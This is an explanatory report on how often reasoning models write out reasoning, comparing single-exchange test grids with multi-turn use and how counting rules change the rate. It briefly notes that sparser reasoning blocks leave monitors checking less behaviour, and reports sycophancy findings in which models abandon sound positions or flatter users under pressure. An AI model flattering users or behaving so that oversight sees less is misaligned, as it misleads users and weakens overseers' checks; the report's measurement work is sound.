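# Measuring how often reasoning models reason, in single-exchange tests and in multi-turn use

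## How reasoning models are run in a conversation

A reasoning model is a language model that can write out its working before it answers, by restating the problem, trying an approach, and checking the result. Some models do this before every reply, but many current ones do it before only some. The share of replies that come with reasoning is called the reasoning rate. Evaluators usually measure it by sending the model each question in a new conversation.

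Most people don't use these models the way single-exchange tests do. Suppose someone opens a new chat and asks when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 3 hours and 35 minutes. The model writes a few lines of working and answers 13:15. Someone else spends four messages planning a holiday with the same model, then asks the same question in the fifth. This time the model answers immediately, with no working. The answer may well be right, but an evaluator who had tried the question on its own would have recorded that the model reasons on it, which is false for the second user.

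The case is invented, but Anthropic's *Steering thinking* tells developers who build on its Claude models that a single conversation may contain turns with reasoning and turns without it.

### The reasoning block

A model writes its reasoning and its answer in the same way, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so the text needs a marker to show where the reasoning ends. Many models with downloadable weights use a pair of tags. The model writes an opening "think" tag, the reasoning, a closing tag, and then the answer. The text between the markers is the reasoning block, which many developers call "thinking".

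The software between the model and the user determines how the block appears. Fireworks, a company that hosts other developers' models, moves the block into a separate field of the response, though for some models the reasoning stays in the main text. Open WebUI, a chat program, searches the output for the tags and puts the text between them in a collapsible panel, as its *Reasoning & Thinking Models* describes. If a model uses tags that the program does not recognise, the reasoning appears in the visible reply.

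The big commercial providers show less of their models' reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, developers never receive Claude's raw reasoning. They get a summary written by a different model or, by default on many Claude models, a block whose text field is empty. OpenAI also hides the raw reasoning but counts its tokens and bills for them. A sample usage record in OpenAI's *Reasoning models* lists 1,024 reasoning tokens out of 1,186 output tokens, so the customer could not read most of the output they paid for. An evaluator checking whether a model reasoned may have only a token count or an empty placeholder, and the result then depends on what the evaluator counts as reasoning.

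### Who decides whether the model reasons

Early reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, reasoned on every question, easy or hard. *When2Think* (Shim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that a small model distilled from R1 used 1,199 tokens on average on the easiest problems of a school mathematics test. Measuring how often such a model reasons is uninformative, because the rate is always 100%.

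Other models have a setting that controls their reasoning. *HRBench* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines this "thinking mode" as a control parameter that sets how many tokens the model may spend on reasoning before its final answer. It describes an on/off switch in Qwen3.5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2.5; effort levels (high, medium, low) in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B; and a maximum number of reasoning tokens in ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. With an on/off switch, whoever sends the request chooses whether the model reasons, so a reasoning rate of 0% or 100% mostly reflects the sender's settings.

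Adaptive reasoning models decide for each reply whether to reason. Current Claude models work this way, and developers can influence the decision through an "effort" setting. According to Anthropic, Claude always reasons at the two highest levels and almost always at "high", the default. At "medium" it may skip reasoning on simple queries, and at "low" it skips reasoning on simple tasks. Adding "Answer directly without deliberating." to a message also suppresses reasoning on that turn, while a sentence in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of a conversation) makes reasoning more or less likely on every turn.

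Only these models need their reasoning rate measured, and only their rate could plausibly change with conversation. If one sentence in the prompt can change whether a model reasons, four earlier exchanges might too.

The way a model learns to choose whether to reason gives another reason for doubt. Shim and colleagues trained their model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems using reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. They forced about half of the attempts to begin with reasoning and the other half to skip it. Correct answers earned a reward plus a bonus, which was largest for answers given without reasoning and shrank as the reasoning grew longer, fastest on easy problems. This can teach a model when a mathematics problem needs reasoning, but it gives the model no practice at making the same decision in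 the middle of a chat about hotels.

The kinds overlap, so a model whose reasoning cannot be turned off does not necessarily reason on every request. Anthropic does not let developers turn reasoning off on Claude Opus 5.5, but the model is adaptive and may still skip reasoning on a simple request. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not accept the effort level "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, but that does not mean they always reason either.

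### What the model reads on the fifth turn

The model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing between one request and the next. Anything it appears to remember from earlier in a chat is text that software has sent it again with the latest request.

DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation* gives an example in which the program first sends one message, asking for the highest mountain in the world, and the model answers Mount Everest. The user then asks, "What is the second?" Because that question would make no sense alone, the program sends three messages: the original question, the model's answer, and the new question. By the fifth turn of a plain chat, the program sends nine messages, five from the user and four from the model.

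OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". It also offers to store the conversation on its servers, so that the developer sends only the new message and an identifier. The earlier text still goes into the model, and OpenAI bills for it as input.

A language model only continues a single sequence of tokens, so a program called the chat template converts the list of messages into one. It writes the messages out in order, with control tokens to show who is speaking, and usually ends with the marker that opens the model's next reply. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most openly available models, compares two chat models built on the same base model, Mistral-7B. One uses instruction markers around each user message, and the other uses a label for each speaker. Hugging Face warns that these models would perform drastically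 worse with the wrong markers.

So at least two programs handle the conversation on the screen before the model reads it as text, and either can change the earlier turns. Most importantly here, the software may remove or keep the old reasoning blocks, and the second user in the train example cannot see which it did.

### Exchanges, turns and steps

An exchange is one user message and the model's reply to it. A turn is one exchange within a conversation, including everything the model does before the next user message. For a chatbot that only talks, a turn is just the message and the reply. When the model can use tools, such as a web search or a program that edits files, a turn can also include its tool use.

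Suppose a user asks for the weather in Paris. The model reasons, calls a weather service, receives "20°C, sunny", and writes a reply to the user. Anthropic treats this sequence as one turn. Each model output is a step, so this turn has two steps, the tool call and the reply. A long coding task can take hundreds of steps in one turn, and the model may reason before only some of them.

Research papers don't always use these terms in the same way. In *When Should Agents Think?*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) train agents (models that carry out tasks through a series of actions) to reason before some actions and take others without reasoning. They call each action a turn, whereas Anthropic would call the whole series one turn. A reader who misses this difference could mistake a rate per action for a rate per user message. In the Paris example, the model reasoned on one of two steps, which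 is 50% of steps but 100% of turns in Anthropic's sense.

### Default serving

Few people change the settings of the software they use. Default serving means the settings and the treatment of earlier turns that a user gets without changing anything. These defaults vary between companies and between successive models from the same company, as the developer guides from Anthropic and OpenAI show.

| Model | Reasoning if the developer sets nothing | Can the developer turn it off? |
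|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Off | Already off |
| Claude Opus 5 | Adaptive | Yes, except at the two highest effort levels |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Adaptive | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Medium effort | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium effort | No |

A developer who switches from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5 and changes only the model's name goes from a model that never reasons to one that almost always does. A published reasoning rate for "Claude" is therefore close to useless if it leaves out the model and the settings. Companies that build chat apps on these models can also add their own settings, so people using the apps may not get the same default as developers.

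### The single-exchange grid

Evaluators usually measure a reasoning rate with a grid of prompts and settings. They send each prompt one or more times under each setting, with no earlier conversation, and count how many replies contain reasoning.

Shim and colleagues ran a test of this type on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems in five levels of difficulty. Their adaptive model reasoned on about 20% of attempts at the easiest level and on more than 70% at the hardest, averaged over five sampling runs. On two sets of harder competition problems, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, it reasoned every time. They also tested three other models on MATH-500, and one of them, Thinkless, used nearly the same amount of computation at every level of difficulty.

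HRBench has the same grid layout as the study by Shim and colleagues but is much bigger. Ning and colleagues tested six models on 1,261 problems from five benchmarks, with twelve combinations of switching method and training, in 527 experiment runs. Like Shim and colleagues, they recorded accuracy and token counts, but they did not record how often the model reasoned. They built this grid because earlier researchers had tested their methods on different models, datasets and settings, so nobody could tell which method was better.

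Grids also take little time and compute to run. Five hundred prompts at three effort levels, with five samples of each, come to 7,500 short requests, and the evaluator can send them all at once because none depends on another. Every model gets identically worded questions, and anyone with the prompts and settings can repeat the test later.

Much of this no longer holds in a conversation. To test the fifth turn, the evaluator needs four earlier turns, and a person or program has to play the user. If each model writes its own earlier replies, each is reading a different text by the fifth turn. These difficulties help explain why people prefer the grid.

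### Does the rate carry over?

A grid measures how often a model reasons at the start of a conversation. Whether that rate holds on the fifth or fiftieth turn is a separate empirical question, which much of the research on reasoning does not address. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026), which studies what happens when software deletes old reasoning from long tool-using sessions, notes that earlier experiments on reasoning text worked on a single turn's prompt and left out the accumulated history. Those experiments tested whether the reasoning helps and whether it is faithful to how the model reached its answer, not how often the model reasons.

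How much the rate of reasoning matters to users depends on the model and the task. In HRBench, Seed-OSS-36B averaged 51.5% accuracy with full reasoning and 27.0% without it, so a user of that model would want to know if it tended to stop reasoning after a few turns. Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better without reasoning (42.4% against 40.9%) and used a third of the tokens, so its users might prefer that it reason less often. These results come from isolated questions, but results in dialogue are similarly mixed. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, reasoning generally helped more with tasks that depend on memory and made almost no difference on tests of holding back an action.

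The evidence is divided on whether reasoning early in a conversation makes up for its absence later. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) studied agents that had to avoid breaking locks on files. Most of the drop in forbidden commands came from reasoning written at the current step, and the drop remained when every earlier reasoning block was removed. However, the environment was small and artificial, and old reasoning did help agents that were not reasoning at the time. Cheng and colleagues found that a plan made at one step can often guide an agent through several more. Their trained agents used 32% to 80% fewer reasoning tokens on four benchmarks and did about as well as agents trained in the standard way. Skipping a reasoning block can therefore either hurt performance or save tokens with little effect on it, and a user cannot tell which from the rate of reasoning alone.

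Single-exchange tests can mislead people who are choosing between models. Suppose two adaptive models both reason on 80% of the prompts in a test grid, but in conversation one stays at 80% while the other falls to 40%. The published comparison would show the same rate for both. Its figures for accuracy, delay and cost would also be wrong for the second model's users, because the model reasoned more often in the test than it does in their conversations. Anthropic advises developers who steer Claude's reasoning by prompt to run a representative sample of their real traffic and count how often reasoning appears.

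Some researchers and companies also read reasoning blocks for signs that a model is misbehaving, which they can't do when a reply has no block. If the model produces blocks less often in real use than the published rate, they are checking less of its behaviour than they think.

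## What a reasoning rate counts

Written as a fraction, the reasoning rate (sometimes called the firing rate) is:

reasoning rate = (replies with a non-empty reasoning block) ÷ (all replies examined)

A model that writes a non-empty reasoning block in 600 of 1,000 replies has a reasoning rate of 60%. The evaluator has to decide what makes a block non-empty and which replies to include, so two evaluators could publish rates tens of percentage points apart for the same replies.

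### What counts as reasoning

The simplest rule counts every reply that contains reasoning tags, which a program can search for. But models sometimes write both tags with nothing between them, and the rule counts those replies too.

Ordinary fine-tuning can make a model do this on every reply, as Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, found. They took four small reasoning models with downloadable weights and trained them further on 2,674 chemistry questions. The answers in this training data included explanations but no reasoning blocks, which is common in the data that companies use to adapt a model. In one version of the data an empty block came before each answer, and in the other there was no block at all. They then tested the models on 256 separate chemistry questions and sorted the replies into four categories:

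- Valid: the block is complete, has something in it, and a program can separate it from the answer.
- Empty: the markers are there but have nothing between them.
- Missing: a program can find no block.
- Truncated: the reasoning starts, but the block never closes properly.

The results for Qwen3-8B, a model from Alibaba, were extreme.

| Qwen3-8B on chemistry | Valid | Empty | Missing | Truncated | Correct answers |
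|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73% | 0% | 0% | 27% | 29% |
| After training with empty blocks | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 54% |
| After training with no blocks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 52% |

Both fine-tuned versions had stopped reasoning on chemistry, yet an evaluator who counted markers would report a reasoning rate of 100% for one and 0% for the other. Accuracy went up in both, so the test scores did not show that the reasoning had stopped.

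Results for the other three models varied. Nemotron-7B collapsed in the same way as Qwen3-8B. Llama-R1-8B fell from 57% valid to almost zero when the training data had no blocks, but reached 71% when it had empty ones. Olmo-3-7B stayed at about 60% in both versions, and nearly all of its failures were truncated blocks. The damage could also spread to other subjects. After training with empty blocks, Qwen3-8B fell from 98% valid to 60% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Twist and colleagues prevented much of this damage by not rewarding the model for reproducing the empty block, which kept Qwen3-8B at 81% valid on chemistry.

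Requiring some text in the block solves the problem of empty markers only if the evaluator can read the block. A program that checks for text would report a 0% rate for the Claude models that leave the text field empty by default.

For models with hidden reasoning, evaluators can instead check the usage record used for billing and count a reply as reasoned if it shows any reasoning tokens. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) used this rule on 17 chatbots in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* and got a rate of 100% for Claude Opus 5.5. But evaluators have to trust the provider's count.

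A one-token threshold also counts reasoning blocks that only note that the question is easy. An evaluator might set a higher minimum to exclude them, but the choice is arbitrary and can change the rate a lot. In the study by Nepal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 reasoned in 75% of its replies, and the median length of that reasoning was 48 tokens. A minimum of 50 tokens would therefore exclude at least half of the replies with reasoning and lower the model's rate to 38% or less.

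The strictest rule counts a reply as reasoned only if it contains a finished reasoning block. This excludes replies that reached the length limit before the block ended, and also replies in which the model left out the closing tag. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's experimental model DiffusionGemma sometimes leaves out the tag when the prompt includes images, even if its reasoning is correct. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images, it scored 54.3 with reasoning and 66.0 without, and its developers attribute the drop at least partly to the missing tags.

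Whether to count unfinished blocks depends on the purpose of the rate. They should count if the purpose is to measure how often a model decides to reason. Qwen3-8B's rate on chemistry before fine-tuning would then be 100%, since all of its non-valid replies were truncated. The 73% rate, which excludes unfinished blocks, is more useful to someone building software that must find the answer after the block.

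### One set of replies, four rates

Suppose a phone company collects 1,000 replies from its support chatbot. An engineer sorts them by what comes before the answer:

- 400 have a finished block of 50 tokens or more.
- 150 have a finished block of fewer than 50 tokens, such as "The user is saying thanks. Reply politely."
- 50 have a block that was still going when the reply hit its length limit.
- 200 have an empty block.
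- 200 have no block.

The engineer can now report any of four rates.

| Counting rule | Replies that count | Reasoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any reasoning marker | 800 | 80% |
| Some text in the block | 600 | 60% |
| Some text, and the block is finished | 550 | 55% |
| Finished, with at least 50 tokens | 400 | 40% |

The 80% rate is hard to defend because a quarter of the replies included in it contain no reasoning. The other three rates are reasonable, but each measures something slightly different. The rate is 60% by the definition at the start of this section, and a careful engineer would add that 50 of the 600 blocks were unfinished.

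A rate based on billed reasoning tokens would probably also be 60%. But if the provider billed the markers as reasoning, the 200 empty blocks would count and the rate would again be 80%.

### Which replies go into the total

The denominator is less disputed than the numerator, but it can change the rate just as much. When a model uses tools, its rate per step can be much lower than its rate per turn, as in the weather example, and the gap grows with the length of the task. If a coding agent takes 40 steps to fix a bug and reasons before eight of them, its rate is 20% per step and 100% per turn. A rate per step also gives long tasks more weight, so one task with 400 steps counts as much as ten tasks with 40 steps each.

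The share of conversations that contain any reasoning is a poor measure of how often a model reasons, because it mostly reflects how long the conversations are. Longer conversations are more likely to include at least one reply with reasoning, even if the model's behaviour never changes. If a model reasons on each reply with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a conversation of n replies contains some reasoning is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 20%, that chance is 20% for one reply, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty.

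Studies also differ in how they count failed replies. Twist and colleagues keep truncated replies in the total but don't count them as valid, so each one lowers the rate. Nepal and colleagues count any reply with more than zero reasoning tokens, even if it uses all its tokens on reasoning and never answers the user. They capped each reply at 5,000 tokens, including reasoning, and GLM 5.3 hit the cap without writing a word to the user 351 times, more than a tenth of its replies. Its reasoning rate of 99% doesn't reflect these failures.

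A third option is to exclude cut-off replies. In the phone company's case, dropping the 50 cut-off replies leaves 950, of which 550 have a finished block. The rate is then 58%, whether or not the engineer requires blocks to be finished. But long reasoning is more likely to hit a limit than short reasoning, so this method discards replies from the questions on which the model reasons most.

### Reasoning in the visible answer

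A model can also reason without using a block. KAT-V1, a model from the Chinese video company Kuaishou, writes a short judgement of whether a question needs reasoning, then a marker that turns reasoning on or off. In one example from *KAT-V1* (Zhan, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the user asks how many metres of ditch nine men can dig in nine days, given what three men can dig in three, and adds "DO NOT THINK!!!" The model turns reasoning off, but its answer still works out how much one man digs in a day, then multiplies by nine men and nine days to get 27 metres. A count based on the marker would record no reasoning in this reply, even though the reply shows the working.

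In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models with reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting if it couldn't be switched off. They measured the text before the final answer in three ways. The first was the share of replies with no such text. The second was how closely the text related to the question, scored by the similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). The third was the share of replies in which the text contained a real step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Restating the question or writing "The answer is" did not count. Another model, GPT-5.5, judged which replies contained such a step, and five human annotators agreed with it 98.8% of the time on average.

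With reasoning off, the models still wrote out inference in 5% of replies to yes/no questions, 46% of replies to multiple-choice questions and 99.7% of replies to open-ended questions. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the open-ended figure was 99.9%. A reasoning rate that counts reasoning blocks would be at or near zero for most of these replies.

The rates for the three kinds of question may differ partly because the open-ended ones were mathematics problems and needed more work. Lei and colleagues checked this by rewriting one set of multiple-choice questions in the other two formats for Qwen3-32B, and found that the format still affected the rate when the problems were the same. The model showed inference in 87% of replies to the original versions, 90% when it had to produce the answer itself, and 37% when it had to confirm or reject a proposed answer.

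On open-ended questions, telling the models to give the final answer directly without any reasoning cut visible inference to 62%. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points among the five models whose reasoning could be fully disabled, so the working was apparently helping.

Software can also cause reasoning to appear in the answer. Some programs save tokens by inserting the closing tag before the model has finished reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that a model sometimes keeps reasoning after the inserted tag and later writes a second closing tag. With QwQ-32B this happened in 34% of replies under one early-stopping method and 23% under another, averaged over five benchmarks. With Qwen3-14B it happened in less than 3%. When they compared different kinds of ending for one model on one benchmark, no reply contained a second tag if the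 model had closed the block itself. A closed block is therefore better evidence that the reasoning is over if the model closed it.

Visible working should not count toward the reasoning rate, because the user reads it as part of the answer and it stays in the conversation when software strips out old reasoning blocks. But a low reasoning rate on its own is weak evidence that a model answered without working through the problem, and an evaluator who wants to claim that should also check the answers for visible working.

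### How long and how good the reasoning is

The reasoning rate counts a 20-token block of reasoning the same as a 20,000-token block. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models with reasoning switched on, mostly at a light setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, GPT-5.5 used 84, Gemini 3 Flash 532, DeepSeek-V3.1 912, and Qwen3.5-397B 2,639, about 80 times as many as Claude. Comparing these models only by how often they reason would miss most of the difference in cost and delay.

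The average number of reasoning tokens per reply equals the reasoning rate times the average length of the reasoning when there is any. A model can therefore halve its reasoning rate without halving its reasoning tokens, if the reasoning it drops is shorter than average. Something like this seems to have happened with KAT-V1. During reinforcement learning, its average reasoning rate fell by about 27% of its starting value, but its average output fell by only 19%, from 9,887 tokens to 8,037. It had mostly stopped reasoning on easier questions, where its reasoning was presumably shorter.

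A reasoning rate also doesn't measure how well a model reasons. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B reasoned less often but about as well as before. It wrote valid reasoning blocks for far fewer of the GSM8K problems, and its overall accuracy dropped from 95% to 80%, but 98% of the replies that still had a valid block were correct. Twist and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini check 100 blocks from before the training and 100 from after it, and it judged 94% and 92% of them correct, respectively.

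That check covered one model and one set of problems, and it used another model as the judge. It also doesn't establish that the reasoning produced the answers. A valid block shows only that the model wrote something where its reasoning should go.

### KAT-V1 and the problem with averages

The KAT-V1 report from July 2025 is an early example of a developer publishing reasoning rates for an adaptive model. Zhan and colleagues recorded how often the model chose the "on" marker on ten benchmarks during training. The average fell from about 90% to 66%. They call this a relative reduction of about 24%, but it is a drop of about 24 percentage points.

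The average combines two different trends. The rate stayed above 80% throughout on two sets of competition mathematics problems, a set of graduate-level science questions and a set of hard programming problems. It fell steadily on GSM8K, two easier programming tests, a Chinese exam benchmark and a test of following instructions. The developers wanted this result, since they were rewarding the model for correctly judging when a question needs reasoning.

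It also means that the 66% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. The same model would have scored higher with more competition problems. The rate also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted, which the report doesn't state. If a model reasons on all 30 problems in AIME 2024 and on half of the 1,319 in GSM8K, the average of its two rates is 75%, but its rate across all the problems pooled together is 51%.

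Zhan and colleagues included conversations in the training data and balanced cases in which reasoning switches on or off partway through. However, the nine benchmarks they name when discussing the rates are all collections of separate questions, so the 66% does not measure how often the model reasons in later turns of a chat.

### Seventeen chatbots in long conversations

Nepal and colleagues measured reasoning in conversations, although their main question was what chatbots do when a user who mentions suicidal thoughts turns down a referral to outside help. In September 2026 they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots. They sent no system prompt and no reasoning setting, so each model used its provider's default. An appendix lists how often each model reasoned.

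| Chatbot | Replies with reasoning | Median reasoning tokens in those replies |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT default model | under 1% | 64 |
| Kimi K3 | 38% | 1,187 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 48 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78% | 307 |
| Grok 4.7 | 81% | 191 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93% | 488 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94% | 408 |
| GLM 5.3 | 99% | 187 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 111 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 100% | 210 |
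| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 275 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 811 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 106 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 195 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 83 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 100% | 380 |

ChatGPT's default model reasoned in 3 of its 2,048 replies, while nine other models reasoned in 100% of theirs, after rounding. Kimi K3 reasoned half as often as Claude Sonnet 5 but at far greater length. With the medians as rough averages, it used about 450 reasoning tokens per reply, compared with Sonnet's 36.

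These rates cover every turn of the conversations. Each conversation opened with a message about suicidal thoughts. The simulated user then declined help up to ten times, or until the chatbot stopped recommending it. After that, the user asked to talk about something else and sent ten lines about medieval history. Each request included the conversation's earlier messages, both the user's scripted lines and the chatbot's replies. It is unclear from the description of the requests whether they also included the chatbot's earlier reasoning.

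Only 2,550 of the 41,450 replies, or 6%, were first replies. Eleven replies in each conversation responded to the change of subject or the history lines, for a total of 28,050, or 68%. So although the study is about suicide risk, its table mostly measures how often chatbots reason when answering history questions, such as what medieval people ate.

The mix also differs between chatbots. Gemini 3.7 Flash almost never stopped recommending help, so the user kept declining, and those exchanges make up about 45% of its replies. The share is about 8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which nearly always stopped after the user first declined. If models reason more about a crisis than about castles, the two chatbots' reasoning rates don't measure quite the same thing, even though the script was the same.

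Nepal and colleagues give one rate per chatbot across all turns, so the table can't show whether reasoning became more or less common as the conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 quickly stopped making referrals, and over four-fifths of its replies came after the user changed the subject. Its 75% rate could come from reasoning in every reply about suicide and about 70% of the rest, or in no replies about suicide and 90% of the rest.

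## What a single-exchange test can and cannot show

A single-exchange grid can't show how reasoning changes over a conversation either, because it covers first turns only. The argument that this matters is short:

1. A model's reply depends on the text the model reads.
2. In a single-exchange grid, the history is always empty.
3. In much real use, it isn't.
4. So the grid measures how often a model reasons on the first turn. The result applies to later turns only if history makes no difference to whether the model reasons.

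The models are stateless, so their replies depend on the text they are given, but not every part of that text has to matter. A model could read four earlier exchanges and still use only the latest message to decide whether to reason. The rate measured in the grid would then hold on every turn.

By definition, the grid covers only exchanges with no earlier turns. The share of real use that has earlier turns is less clear and varies a lot between products.

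### How much use has a history

Most conversations in the older public collections are single exchanges. According to *ThoughtTrace* (2026), they make up more than 60% of WildChat, a large set of conversations with ChatGPT, and 67% of LMSYS-Chat-1M, a million conversations with 25 models. *ThoughtTrace*'s own conversations are longer, with a median of eight messages, or four exchanges.

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok had shared through public links. The median conversation had two exchanges, and the mean was 4.62. People probably share long, interesting chats more often than quick questions, so both figures may be higher than in ordinary use.

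Sessions with agents are longer still. Lv, Zhu and colleagues (*PersonaForge*, 2026) counted user messages in 16,000 agent sessions, half from two public datasets and half from an assistant deployed in-house. Users sent more than one message in 75.9% of the sessions, and the median for those sessions was ten messages.

A reasoning rate counts replies, however, so the relevant number is the share of replies that come after the first turn, not the share of conversations with only one exchange. A ten-turn conversation adds one first reply and nine later ones. LMSYS-Chat-1M averages 2.02 exchanges per conversation, so slightly more than half of its replies come on the second turn or later, even though two-thirds of its conversations have only one exchange. The share of later replies is 78% in the data from Yan and colleagues and about 95% in the agent sessions. Perplexity, which people use much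 like a search engine, is the exception. Its chats average 1.41 exchanges, so 71% of its replies are first replies, and a grid suits it fairly well.

### Two conditional probabilities

Let R mean that a reply contains a non-empty reasoning block. Let x be the user's latest message and h the conversation before it. For a given model and settings, a grid estimates

P(R | x, h = ∅)

where ∅ is an empty history, and averages it over the grid's prompts. On a later turn, the probability that the model reasons is

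P(R | x, h)

and the rate that users experience is the average of this over the messages and histories in their conversations. For any given message, the two probabilities are equal if

P(R | x, h) = P(R | x, ∅) for every history h that users produce.

Anyone who quotes a grid's result as "the model's reasoning rate" assumes, usually without saying so, that once you know the latest message, the history doesn't help you predict whether the model will reason. Statisticians call this conditional independence.

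Even if it held, the rate could still change during a conversation, because the messages change. People write "thanks" and "make it shorter" on the fifth turn, and few evaluators put those in a grid. So the evaluator also has to assume that the grid's prompts resemble the messages people send later on. (The two averages could also match by luck, with rises on some messages cancelling out falls on others.)

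Suppose a model reasons on 95% of first turns, 70% of second turns, 50% of third turns and 40% of fourth turns. Over conversations of exactly four turns, it reasons on (95 + 70 + 50 + 40) ÷ 4 = 63.75% of turns. A single-exchange test using typical first messages would give 95%. That figure is correct for first turns, and adding more prompts or samples would make it more precise without bringing it closer to 63.75%.

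Mixing in short conversations narrows the gap less than one might expect. If 60 of 100 conversations end after one exchange and the other 40 run to four, there are 220 replies. The model reasons in 159 of them (72%), still 23 percentage points below the grid's rate.

The grid does set some limits on the overall rate without any assumption about history. If a share f of all replies are first replies, and the model reasons on a share g of those, the overall rate is lowest when the model never reasons later, at f × g. It is highest when the model always reasons later, at f × g + (1 − f). With a grid rate of 95%, and assuming that the grid's prompts resemble real first messages, the limits are:

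| Source of the replies | First replies | Possible overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, Perplexity only | 71% | 67% to 96% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 50% | 47% to 98% |
| Yan and colleagues, all five services | 22% | 21% to 99% |
| Lv and colleagues, agent sessions | 5% | 5% to nearly 100% |

Real models are unlikely to match either of these extremes, but for agents, a grid alone rules out almost none of the range.

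### Behaviour that appears after the first reply

Several recent experiments show that other behaviours change over a conversation. One is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of the truth.

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests eight current models in five-exchange conversations with a simulated user, another language model that follows a plan but reacts to the tested model's replies. In one scenario, the user is anxious about a performance review and keeps pressing the model to justify manipulating test data. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript and quotes any failure. Across 390 scenarios built to provoke sycophancy, the failure rate ranged from 26% for Grok 4.6 to 64% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures the judge quoted, 94% came after the first reply, as did 99% of the most severe.

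Four of the five replies come after the first, so 80% of failures would fall there even if they were spread evenly, which makes those percentages less striking. A later reply was still about four times as likely as the first to contain the cited failure. The design explains some of that difference, because the most common failure was abandoning a sound position under pressure, which a model can't do until it has taken one. Even so, a test that sent only the opening messages would have missed nearly all of these failures.

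*FIGS* can't separate the effect of the conversation history from that of the latest message, because the user's messages become more insistent as the history grows. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) kept the final message the same. It took requests from AlpacaEval, a standard set of single-exchange instructions, and put exchanges on related topics before them, making conversations of up to eight user messages. Every request made sense without the earlier ones. GPT-4.1 then compared each model's answer at the end of the conversation with the same model's answer to the request alone.

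A score of 50% would mean the earlier turns made no difference on balance. Nine of the ten models scored lower, from 34.0% for Olmo 3.1 32B to 48.5% for Qwen 3 32B. Only Qwen 3 8B, at 53.2%, did better with the earlier turns than without them.

Some of this loss may be due to answer length. Model judges tend to prefer longer answers, and this comparison doesn't correct for that. Graf and colleagues also ran a length-corrected comparison of every model's answers with a fixed set from GPT-4. On that measure, seven of the ten models lost less than two percentage points or gained. The other three, including GPT-5 Chat, lost five to eight.

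Training seems to be part of the cause. When Graf and colleagues trained a partly finished version of Olmo 3 7B on 10,000 extra synthetic conversations, its score against itself rose from 30.1% to 42.9%. This suggests that adaptive models trained on separate problems, like that of Shim and colleagues, may do poorly in conversation.

### Changing the model's own earlier replies

A history has two halves, the user's messages and the model's replies, and some researchers change only the replies.

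Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, split 48 school mathematics problems into pieces and revealed one piece per message, over four to nine turns. In one version, the model received both the user's messages and its own earlier replies, as in an ordinary chat. In the other, it received only the user's messages. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems with its earlier replies and 90% without them. Mistral-7B solved 6% with them and 35% without. Llama-4 Scout solved 85% with them and 96% without, though that difference could be due to chance.

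With its earlier replies in its context, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information on the last turn, even though the user had already supplied everything. It answered when those replies were left out. Its behavior on earlier turns apparently carried over to the next one, and a choice about whether to reason could plausibly carry over too.

In a longer test by Şenol, models had to track changing quantities, such as stock in a warehouse, over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although the questions got no harder. Replacing the transcript with a correct summary kept accuracy more than 50 points higher. But the summary also gave the models the right figures, so this result can't show how much of the drop came from their earlier replies.

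Old replies can also help. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) took finished conversations in which users had revealed a task piece by piece. They replaced every earlier reply with "Acknowledged" and had the same model answer the last message again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The average change is small, but there were large effects in both directions. Scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that required function calls and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149, while the other four models' scores rose. On tasks that a model either passes or fails, the edit turned 51% of failures into passes and 15% of passes into failures. Some of those switches are probably noise. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their strongest edits to single replies, only 43 had the same kind of effect in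 all three runs.

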